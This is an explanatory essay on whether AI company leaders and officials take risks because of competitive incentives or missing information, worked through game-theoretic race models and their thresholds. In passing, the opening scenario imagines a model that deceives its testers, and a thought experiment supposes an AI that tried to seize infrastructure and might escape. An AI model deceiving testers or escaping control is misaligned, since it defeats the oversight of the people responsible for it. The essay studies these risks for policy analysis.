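# Incentives versus information in AI leaders' decisions

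## The question and why it matters

A small number of people decide how fast and how carefully companies build the most capable AI systems. They are the heads and boards of a few firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the officials who could restrain them. Some researchers and funders want to make these people's decisions safer by giving them better analysis. Part of that effort goes into AI reasoning tools, which use AI to help people forecast, check claims, compare options or examine their own reasoning. Whether this can work depends on why leaders take risks. A leader who takes a risk out of ignorance may stop after learning more, but one who takes it because of competition, money, a career or internal politics may already know everything in the analysis.

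Suppose the head of an AI company has the computers ready to train its next model, but her safety staff cannot rule out that the finished model will deceive its testers, and they want two more months to improve the tests. A rival seems likely to start a similar run within weeks. She starts the run without waiting. An outsider cannot tell from this whether she thought the staff were wrong, or thought they might well be right but started anyway because waiting would have given the rival the lead and perhaps lost her the job. A better forecast of the danger might have stopped her if she thought the staff were wrong, but if she was worried about the rival or her job, she could have agreed with the forecast and still started the run.

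In November 2026 Anthropic faced a similar choice. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). It will wait longer if it has not made satisfactory progress by January. Outsiders still could not be sure why it waited. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage anyway.

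### Information, incentives and the binding constraint

A decision is under an *information constraint* if it would change once the decision-maker knew or understood more, even with the same rewards and penalties. It is under an *incentive constraint* if it would change only when rewards, penalties or rivals' behaviour changed, however much the decision-maker knew. The *binding constraint* is the only limit whose loosening, by itself, would change the decision. For example, a bakery with a full oven and spare flour bakes no more bread when flour gets cheaper, because oven space is the binding constraint.

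For the company head, the definitions amount to two thought experiments about whether she would still start the run. The first improves only her knowledge and keeps her investors, board, pay and rival the same, while the second changes those four and leaves her knowledge alone.

Someone with one grant to give or one year to spend has to choose whether to work on incentives or information first. Both matter in nearly every decision of this kind, so saying so doesn't help them choose. If the company head would start the run even with perfect foresight, a year's work on forecasting changes nothing until somebody has dealt with the rival. Once the rival has credibly agreed to wait, the forecast may begin to matter, because she can now delay and needs to know for how long. Some decisions would change only if both limits were loosened together. In those cases, money spent on one alone is wasted,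 and a funder who wants to address both needs a joint programme rather than a little work on each.

### The plan to improve decisions, step by step

Lukas Finnveden argues for reasoning tools in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means how people find out what is true. He thinks most of the risk that AI systems seize control comes from "unforced errors". Almost no powerful person wants that outcome, but many underestimate its probability. His estimate of the chance of a takeover would more than halve if he could expect powerful people to hold well-calibrated beliefs about it. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that most harmful decisions come from misreading a situation, missing the consequences or failing to find a solution that is better for everyone, and that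 few come from malice. People can see a danger and still fail to reach an agreement, so 80,000 Hours recommends tools for negotiating and verifying agreements as well as tools for forecasting and fact-checking.

For a forecasting or analysis tool to make the training run safer, four things have to happen:

1. Somebody builds a tool that is good at the question the company head faces.
2. She, or someone she listens to, uses it on that question before she decides.
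3. She believes the result.
4. The belief changes her choice.

The first two steps are already hard. Traders will pay for AI that forecasts markets, but few customers will pay for AI that forecasts the effects of a training run, and institutions can take years to adopt a tool that already works. An incentive constraint blocks the fourth step, and can do so even when the first three have gone perfectly. The tool is accurate and the company head reads and accepts its output, but the run still starts on schedule. A funder who judged the tool by its accuracy and number of users would consider it a success.

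### Two games

People who argue about incentives in AI usually borrow one of two games from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race together. In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, and to race if it is not. The name comes from Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) applies the parable to competition over AI.

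An August 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates both games with nuclear weapons. In the first, an arsenal costs a country 1 to build and lets it take 2 from its neighbour if the neighbour has none. In the second, both countries have arsenals and either could strike first. A first strike destroys some but never all of the victim's weapons, so the victim hits back. The numbers below are one country's gains and losses.

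| | Other country holds back | Other country goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Building an arsenal (prisoner's dilemma)** | | |
| Hold back | 0 | −2 |
| Build | 1 | −1 |
| **Striking first (stag hunt)** | | |
| Hold back | 0 | −5 |
| Strike | −2 | −4 |

When the choice is whether to build, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and end at −1, although both could have had 0. Learning the other's plans does not help, since a country that discovers its neighbour is holding back still gains by building. When the choice is whether to strike, a country that trusts its neighbour does best by holding back, and only one that fears an attack does better by attacking. The fearful country lacks *assurance*, which is good reason to believe that rivals are holding back and will go on doing so.

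The difference between the two games matters to anyone who hopes to help by providing information. Better knowledge of rivals can end a stag hunt peacefully if the rivals are willing to hold back, which is why the post treats verification as the hard part. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs instead. Which game the AI race resembles depends on how likely and how bad the players think a catastrophe would be, compared with the prize for winning.

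### The view that leaders do not know enough

In 2024 a participant in a training programme for AI safety researchers expressed this view through a thought experiment about Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind. In it, an AI model has already tried and failed to take control of important infrastructure. DeepMind is preparing what its staff expect to be the last training run before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability in every area, and OpenAI is about to start its own. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, convinces every member of Alphabet's board that the next model has a 50% chance of escaping, and that an escaped model would have a 50% chance of wiping out humanity within five years. Going ahead therefore means a 50% chance of becoming the most powerful company ever, a 25% chance of a large catastrophe that humanity survives and a 25% chance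 of extinction.

The author expects the board to stop. It would put all of DeepMind's resources into control and alignment and begin the run only when confident it was safe, even if OpenAI got there first, because the directors would otherwise be risking their own lives. The author could think of three reasons a board might continue, and found all of them unlikely: it does not mind AI replacing humanity, it is extraordinarily willing to take risks, or it deludes itself.

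The author also called the research unfinished and doubted that any real board would get so clear a picture. Directors would not know what was happening at other companies and would have no signal that training had become dangerous. Engineers' worries may never reach the boardroom, and nobody has tested the risk models on an event like this one. Most of these doubts concern gaps in knowledge, so they do little to weaken the information view and, if anything, show where better information would help.

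OpenAI's run is a harder problem for the argument. If it is as dangerous as DeepMind's and goes ahead regardless, Alphabet's directors may face much the same chance of dying whether or not they stop, and stopping would mean giving up the rewards of going ahead. Stopping protects them only to the extent that a second run would add to the danger, OpenAI is more careful, or a public halt at Alphabet would lead others to stop. Even a board that fully understood the danger would therefore have to judge how careful its rivals are and whether they would stop too.

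A statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports the information view more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes that people can build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If he is taken at his word, a change of belief alone would halt Anthropic, even if its investors, its rivals and China stayed exactly as they are, which is by definition an information constraint. That belief is also open to dispute. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the same sentence and argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China.

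But the remark sets a high bar for stopping. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, and he has not stopped. Another commenter on StanislavKrym explained how continuing can be consistent with that estimate. Someone who expects AI to turn out well about 80% of the time if their own company builds it quickly, and about 60% if a competitor does, would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. The remark commits Anthropic to stopping if it concludes that safety cannot be achieved, but doesn't specify what the company would do if it put the chance of catastrophe at 40%.

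The gaps in knowledge look plainer among officials. The online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a page titled *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* Its writers often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AI under control, and regularly meet people in the industry who say regulation will fix the problem. If that is accurate, each group is relying on the other for a safeguard that does not exist, and either might act differently if it found out.

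### The view that leaders know and race anyway

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that the heads of AI companies understand the danger well enough. In an interview described in Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says they are "really quite terrified" but cannot leave the race. If one of them refused to release another system until researchers had solved the problem of controlling it, the company would go out of business, its investors would fire its head, and "no good would come of it". Russell says that Amodei and Hassabis both said in 2026 that they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Another company head told him that governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best case because the alternative was a larger, perhaps irreversible disaster later. On this view, only outside force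 can stop the race, and these leaders don't need a forecast of the danger.

Companies and officials describe their position in much the same way. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others (Quartz, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries, saying "We can't pause" because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

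Economic theory shows that the account is at least coherent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. This happens even when every firm judges the danger correctly.

Real companies may not behave like this. Russell relies largely on what company heads say, and it is convenient for them to say that their rivals leave them no choice. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Leaders who carry on at a 10 or 25% risk might also stop at 90%. And part of the trap may be a belief. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs (openparliament.ca)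 that company heads want something to step in and defuse the race but generally do not think it possible. If they are wrong, they do lack information, though about politics rather than AI.

### Motivated belief

Suppose the company head thinks her safety staff worry too much, partly because her company's year would be wrecked if they were right. This is a *motivated belief*, one she holds sincerely but that her interests or wish for comfort have shaped. It looks like an information constraint, since she is wrong about a fact and would act differently if she weren't. But the same motives will also shape how she interprets any new evidence.

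*Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the same *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, argues that the cynical answer, that everyone in AI is playing a rational game, is overdone. It puts more weight on habit, optimism and beliefs that people state without feeling them. It contrasts bridge engineers, who aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, with AI researchers, who casually swap double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of human extinction. It adds that the people who in 2015 expected alignment to be really difficult did not found OpenAI. If so, the industry may have ended up with optimists in charge without any of them deceiving themselves. The paper also cites Ronald Fisher, a smoker whose work others used to cast doubt on the link between cigarettes and lung cancer. A lack of statistical training can't explain his case, because he was a founder of modern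 statistics.

This possibility bears on Amodei's promise to stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei "has to take this position" (that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable) because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The belief could be true even though it is convenient, but Anthropic has promised to stop if it reaches a conclusion that it has strong reasons to avoid.

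For someone building a reasoning tool, motivated belief makes the third step of the plan fail, and making the tool more accurate may not fix this. Introducing the tool at the right time might, since Forethought suggests that people are more willing to adopt new methods of inquiry while they still expect the results to agree with them.

### The order of the diagnosis

To find out which limit binds on a particular decision, an analyst can work through these steps:

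1. Calculate the *threshold belief*, the probability of catastrophe at which the decision-maker's best choice changes, and ask whether any finding could carry her across it. If none could, the *value of information*, meaning how much better she expects to do by learning something before choosing, is zero.
2. Work out what knowledge of rivals would do, which depends on the game they are playing.
3. Find out who actually decides and what each person stands to gain, since "the company" or "the government" is usually a group of people bargaining with one another.
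4. Where a belief looks mistaken, tell honest error from self-serving belief.
5. Look at what decision-makers did when they got better evidence.
6. Test the resulting explanation against decisions that companies and governments have really taken.
7. Choose a remedy that loosens the binding constraint, and check afterwards whether the decision changed.

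## Calculating what belief would change the decision

If a patient will have an operation whatever a scan shows, the scan can't help her decide whether to have it. The *value of information* measures how much information would improve a decision on average. To calculate it, an analyst lists the possible findings, works out the expected result of the best choice after each one, and averages those results, weighted by how likely each finding is. The analyst then subtracts the expected result of the best choice without the information.

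A forecast is useful for a decision only if it could move the decision-maker's belief about the danger across the threshold where her choice changes. A rough forecast that could do this is more useful than a very accurate one that couldn't. The August 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a model simple enough that we can calculate this threshold by hand.

### The threshold in a two-player race

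Two players each choose between racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and holding back. Winning the race is worth W. Losing is worth L, which is negative because the winner uses its AI to take things from the loser. There is a chance q that the winner's AI is misaligned, and then both players get D, the value of a catastrophe, which is also negative. The post assumes that the players are equally likely to win if both race, that losing is as bad as winning is good (so L = −W), and that nothing happens if neither builds. One player's expected payoffs are then:

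- 0 if both hold back
- (1 − q)W + qD if it races alone
- (1 − q)L + qD if the rival races alone
- (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD if both race, which comes to just qD because W and L cancel

Against a rival who holds back, racing pays only if (1 − q)W + qD is above zero. Rearranging gives the threshold:

q* = 1 / (1 + |D|/W)

Here |D| is how bad catastrophe is, written as a positive number. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

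L does not appear in the formula. The post uses this to answer Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". His reason was that a side that holds back is helpless if its rival builds an AI that works. Ash's figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The fear of losing makes holding back alone more painful, but it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

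Suppose W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so the threshold is 10%. The figures for this example and its later variations are this reference's own calculations. The table shows one player's payoffs at two levels of danger.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **q = 5% (prisoner's dilemma)** | | |
| Hold back | 0 | −1.40 |
| Race | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| **q = 20% (stag hunt)** | | |
| Hold back | 0 | −2.60 |
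| Race | −1.00 | −1.80 |

If the company head deciding on her training run estimates the danger at 5%, she does better by racing regardless of what the rival does. At 20%, she does better by matching the rival's choice. Now suppose a careful study raises her estimate from 5% to 8%, an increase of more than half. Racing alone still earns her 0.20, so she still races.

The value of a study depends on whether its possible results would lead to different decisions. Suppose she is sure the rival will hold back, and thinks there is a three-in-four chance that q is 5% and a one-in-four chance that it is 20%. Her average estimate is 8.75%, so without a study she races and expects 0.125. If a study could tell her which value is right, she would race at 5% and hold back at 20%, for an average of 0.375. The study is therefore worth 0.25 to her, a quarter of the value of winning. If the two possible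 values were 5% and 8%, an equally good study would be worth nothing, because she would race either way.

The post's author thinks that most heads of Western AI companies already believe in the risk strongly enough to make the game a stag hunt. Like Amodei, Elon Musk has put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero" and Hassabis "probably non-negligible". But "not zero" could be above or below any threshold, and even a stated number is little help without the ratio of |D| to W. A leader who puts the risk at 25% would still race against a restrained rival if she thought catastrophe was less than three times as bad as winning is good.

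### A rival who races anyway

If the rival will race whatever the company head does, only the right-hand column of the table matters to her. Racing gives her (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD, and holding back gives her (1 − q)L + qD. Both expressions contain qD because a misaligned AI harms everyone no matter who built it, so that term cancels. Racing is therefore better by (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. In the example, racing is better by 0.95 when q is 5% and by 0.80 when it is 20%, so the study that was worth 0.25 to her is now worth nothing, even though it could still show that the danger is four times what she hoped.

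*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds a theory of the race to AGI on this cancellation. A player who deploys AGI first pays an investment cost I and wins a prize V if the AI turns out to be aligned, which has probability π. If it is misaligned, both players lose D, which Tan writes as a positive number. When the winner takes everything, the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V is greater than I/π, regardless of D. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, which compares deploying with nothing happening, V would have to exceed a much higher threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

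Tan calls the gap between the two bars the "suicide region". A player in this region deploys despite expecting a loss, because letting the rival deploy would be worse. With an 80% chance of alignment, an investment cost of 0.2 and a catastrophic loss of 9, players deploy for any prize above 0.25, although deployment is worth its risks only for prizes above 2.5. A worse catastrophe widens the region without delaying deployment. If the loss is 99 instead, the lower bar stays at 0.25 and the upper one rises to 25.

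This seems to contradict the post, in which a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier. But the two thresholds assume different behavior by the rival. The post's threshold comes from the left-hand column, where the rival holds back and holding back means that nothing happens. Tan's comes from the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates. He makes this explicit when he contrasts his model with earlier work on the choice to start a race. In his model, the race is already under way and the opponent accelerates by default. He also works out a nuclear standoff in which waiting means survival, and there a larger disaster does raise the threshold for attacking. If the cost I is set to zero, his nuclear formula rearranges exactly into the post's q*.

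So before asking how good a forecast of catastrophe is, an analyst has to ask whether the decision-maker thinks her rival will race whatever she does. If she does think so, and the assumptions of these models hold, the forecast cannot change her choice. Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead, by making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable and by sharing the winner's prize.

In Tan's model, some information matters even against a rival who is certain to deploy, because the disaster cancels out only if both players' systems are equally safe. A player who thinks her own AI is safer has an extra incentive to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D times the difference between the two systems' chances of being aligned. If she gives her own system an 80% chance and the rival's 60%, the premium in the example is 1.8, which is more than the whole prize. The premium also grows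 with D, so the players who worry most about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry. It is negative if she thinks the rival's system is safer. If the rival's system has an 80% chance of being aligned, she should let the rival win once her own chance falls below 74%. An honest comparison of the two companies' safety could therefore persuade her not to deploy, even though a forecast of the overall danger could not change her decision.

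### When joining the race adds to the danger

The post and Tan both assume that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one player races or two. Suppose instead that a rival racing alone carries a 10% risk, and that the company head would increase it by joining. If she holds back, she expects 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−9) = −1.8. If she joins and the combined risk is r, she expects −9r, because she is equally likely to win or lose and those payoffs cancel. Holding back alone is better only if joining would more than double the risk, to above 20%. This threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, holding back would be better even if joining raised the risk only from 10% to 11%.

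Whether a second racer could add that much risk depends on why AI systems go wrong. If both companies use the same methods and those methods share a flaw, the two systems will fail together, so the second adds almost no risk. It also adds none if the first superintelligence prevents any other from being built, as the post assumes. But if the systems fail independently and either could cause a catastrophe, two 10% risks combine to 19%, and two 20% risks to 36%. The game is then a stag hunt only when each system's risk is between 10% and 11.1%. Above 11.1%, the company head should hold back whatever the rival does, so she needs no assurance about the rival. The post's author grants in the comments that if even the loser's misaligned AI can cause doom, there is a range of high probabilities for which restraint is the best choice regardless of what the rival does. Researchers can investigate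 how far two companies' systems would fail for the same reasons, and the answer could in principle stop a leader who is certain that her rival will race.

Real decisions are also rarely between racing and never building. The company head's safety staff want two more months. Suppose both companies are equally likely to win if she starts now, either one's AI carries a 10% risk if it wins, and two months of better testing would cut the risk of hers to 8%. Starting now gives her an expected payoff of −0.9. If she waits and her chance of winning falls from 50% to p, her expected payoff is 2p − 1.8, so waiting is better as long as p stays above 45%. If the tests would cut her risk to 5%, waiting is better as long as p stays above about 39%. She needs to know how much the two months would reduce the risk and how much they would reduce her chance of winning. Either answer might change her mind, even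 though the rival isn't slowing down. A forecast of the total danger from AI would be of little use to her here.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a full model of this kind of gradual choice. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk grows as that gap widens. Which behaviour is stable depends on how large the danger is relative to the profits at stake. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable pattern of behaviour. When it is intermediate, racing and *pacing* (deliberately slowing development without necessarily stopping it) are both stable. When it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not.

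The size of the danger matters in this model, unlike in Tan's, because the leading firm can reduce it by pausing, which lets safety research catch up and makes both firms safer. Faster safety research also favours pacing, but in one version of the model both firms may still race even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI does. The firms in the model care only about profits, so a leader who also cared about other people's deaths would find pacing easier to sustain.

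### Four strategic worlds and the RAND model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. A state can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which in the model removes the risk. Their main variable is the cost of catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely. The others are the gap between the two states, the advantage the winner gets over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. Depending on these, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

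- **Safe Harmony:** catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause, whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** the two states are in a stag hunt.
- **Preemption:** both states race, and no other outcome is stable.
- **Subversion:** the state in front pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the one behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

Their formulas allow a comparison with the running example. Between equally capable states, with a winner who takes everything and fairly low uncertainty, the states are in Preemption if catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. If the uncertainty doubles, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that sprinting will win it the race. Subversion needs a large gap. If the leading state would win 88% of the time when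 both follow the same policy, Subversion is the outcome when the cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6. (These figures are also this reference's calculations.)

In this model, a state therefore has just enough reason to pause alone if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. In the post's model, it would pause alone only if doom were certain. The results differ because the models treat pausing differently. In the post, a player that holds back while its rival races has lost. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pausing state keeps working safely and still wins about 18% of the time, with no catastrophe when it does. Pausing alone cuts the total risk from 15% to about 12%. An analyst using either model has to decide which kind of pause is available, and it is generous to assume that a pause removes all risk from the pausing state's AI.

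Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. If they are right, changing beliefs could move states from Preemption to Trust without any change in rewards. But these indicators measure how many people are worried, while the model depends on how leaders weigh a catastrophe against winning, so they don't show whether any government is above 1.6.

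*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, uses an even simpler model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost c.

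A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it. If that is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a stag hunt (a "coordination game" in the paper). Restraint can therefore be stable even when the shared danger, c, is smaller than A − B, the value of coming first instead of second. For example, suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2, a difference of 8, and a country at the baseline pace has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating alone is then worth only 2, so a c of 3 is enough to make restraint stable.

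In both of RAND's games, accelerating remains the best reply to a rival who accelerates. One accelerating country is enough to cause all of c, so c again cancels out of the comparison. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and note that the results would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

They also extend the model to many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Until it does, countries earn ordinary returns on their investment. If steady development earns more than rushing during that time, a country that thinks AGI is far off has good reason to be patient. Suppose that rushing brings a net gain of 1 in the round when AGI arrives, and that steady development earns 0.25 more than rushing in every other round. Restraint is then stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 20%. A forecast of when AGI will arrive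 can therefore change the best choice even if it includes nothing about how dangerous AGI is, and a forecast that AGI will arrive soon favours racing.

Another RAND author, Root (2026), reaches a similar turning point from a more pessimistic start. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, and only including accumulating existential risks creates possible conditions for cooperation.

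### Whether racing is even selfishly wise

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the post's central point almost four years earlier, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She starts with an arms race like the post's, in which building also costs one unit but the prize is ten. She then adds a 50% chance that everyone loses ten units if anybody builds. A country that builds alone now expects to lose one unit, because it is equally likely to gain ten or lose ten and building still costs one. In this version of the race, each side should do whatever the other does.

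Her stronger claim is that racing may be a mistake even for a selfish player whose rival is already racing at full speed. In one of her spreadsheet models, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. The rival spends everything on speed. A player who spends everything on safety gives up any chance of winning, but half of the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. In the model, this player should go as slowly as possible, although most people would probably say it should race, because taking the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system.

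This is another case where the catastrophe doesn't cancel out, because the player's choice now changes how dangerous the rival's AI is. The result depends on the rival using the safety work, which a friend of Grace's doubted when she argued the point. Grace herself says the models "probably aren't very good", but they do show that the answer is sensitive to numbers nobody has established.

If AI is dangerous enough, she argues, building it is like eating sand. Hardly anyone eats sand, and this takes no treaty, because people know it isn't in their interest. Likewise, if AI were bad for whoever built it, good information would be enough to stop everyone except those who were irrational or had unusual values. The whole industry would then be racing by mistake, which would be a pure case of an information constraint.

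The fact that companies are racing doesn't show that their incentives reward racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get such a prize. Their haste isn't evidence that the horses hold treasure. An outsider diagnosing an incentive constraint therefore needs evidence about the payoffs as well as the behaviour.

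*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defends a similar conclusion about states. It starts from a standard prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and restraint alone 0. It cuts the joint race to 1 because of the catastrophes it could bring. It also cuts racing alone to 3, because a country that reaches AGI first may not be able to dominate its rivals, who could steal its model, sabotage its data centres or be only slightly behind. Racing alone is then no better than joint restraint, so a country that expects restraint has no reason to race. The paper warns that only the order of the numbers is meaningful. The running example gives a similar result, though, since halving the stakes of winning and losing lowers its threshold from 10% to about 5%.

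They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that racing oneself makes a rival more likely to race. This effect can matter even below the threshold. If q is 5% and the company head's racing would make her rival sure to race, racing gives her −0.45. She does better by holding back if the chance that the rival then races anyway is below about 32%. A company with several rivals and little influence over any of them would find it hard to get the chance that low.

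Another reply to Grace is that some leaders may want what AI could bring so much that racing is wise for them. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual dies of old age or ends up "living approximately forever". The post's author answered that most officials don't take longer life into account, but company heads very well might. If a leader thinks winning is four times as good as catastrophe is bad, her threshold is 80%, and hardly any forecast will reach it.

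Longer life might not depend on winning, however, since a rival's aligned AI could cure diseases too. Suppose it adds 3 to the value of any safe outcome, so that winning is worth 4 and losing 2. At a 20% risk, a joint race is now worth 0.6 to each player, which is more than they get from joint restraint. Both will prefer the race until the risk passes 25%, so they are no longer in a dilemma, and neither assurance about the other nor a treaty would interest them. This is a serious objection to hoping that self-interest will produce a permanent ban. It is a weaker objection to pacing, because a leader who waits two years gives up only two years of the benefits and adds her own chance of dying in that time, which for most people is a few per cent at most.

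### How the calculation can mislead

The threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be, and nobody can look that ratio up. As the ratio rises from 1 to 99, the threshold falls from 50% to 1%, so the choice of ratio largely determines the diagnosis. An analyst who thinks leaders only need better forecasts can choose a ratio that puts the threshold just above leaders' present beliefs, and one who thinks forecasts are useless can choose a ratio that puts it above any belief a forecast could produce. It is safer to calculate the threshold for a wide range of ratios and to trust the diagnosis only if it holds for most of them.

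Evidence about danger often also changes how much winning is worth. If tests show that a new model is much more capable than expected, the company head may raise her estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% and also decide that winning is worth 3 instead of 1. Her threshold then rises from 10% to 25%, so she still races even though her estimate of the risk has quadrupled. Abraham and colleagues note that their own model leaves out this kind of link between costs and rewards.

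The calculation also has to specify whose payoffs it uses. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational player, but admit that a governing party facing an election may prefer policies that are bad for the country in the long run. A company's directors, investors and chief executive may likewise each have a different W, and so a different threshold.

People may not respond to probabilities as the calculation assumes, either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers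 had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round.

Cancellation cannot explain this, because the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it. The result suggests that people in a race watch each other more than they watch the danger. It is still weak evidence about AI companies, because the participants had nothing like a company or a life at stake, and the researchers examined the effect of the opponent's moves only after their planned tests had found nothing.

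Finally, the formula gives one threshold, but both leaders' estimates of the risk have to cross it. Suppose the company head comes to believe that the risk is 20% while her rival still puts it at 5%. The rival will race whatever she does. If she knows this, her best response is to race too, so convincing her of the risk has not changed her decision. Even if the rival's estimate also rises to 20%, she will keep racing until she learns that it has.

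## Working out what knowledge of rivals would do

A company head who has become convinced that her next training run is dangerous still has to guess what her rival will do. She could learn how dangerous the technology is, how far along the rival is, or what the rival intends. All three kinds of news can be called transparency, but they affect her choice differently. News about the danger matters if it is enough to change her best choice. In a stag hunt, where each company would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, news that the rival intends to hold back can be enough for her to do the same. News of the rival's progress lets her judge how much she would gain by cutting corners, which could be a lot or nothing. If she hears that the rival is six months behind, she has time for the two months of testing that her safety staff want, but she may cancel the tests if she hears that it is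 only two weeks behind.

### When knowing more about capabilities adds danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out this effect in a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
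- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI.
- That AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits every team.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions can lower a score by at most 1, so skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, and cutting corners mostly decides it when µ is small.

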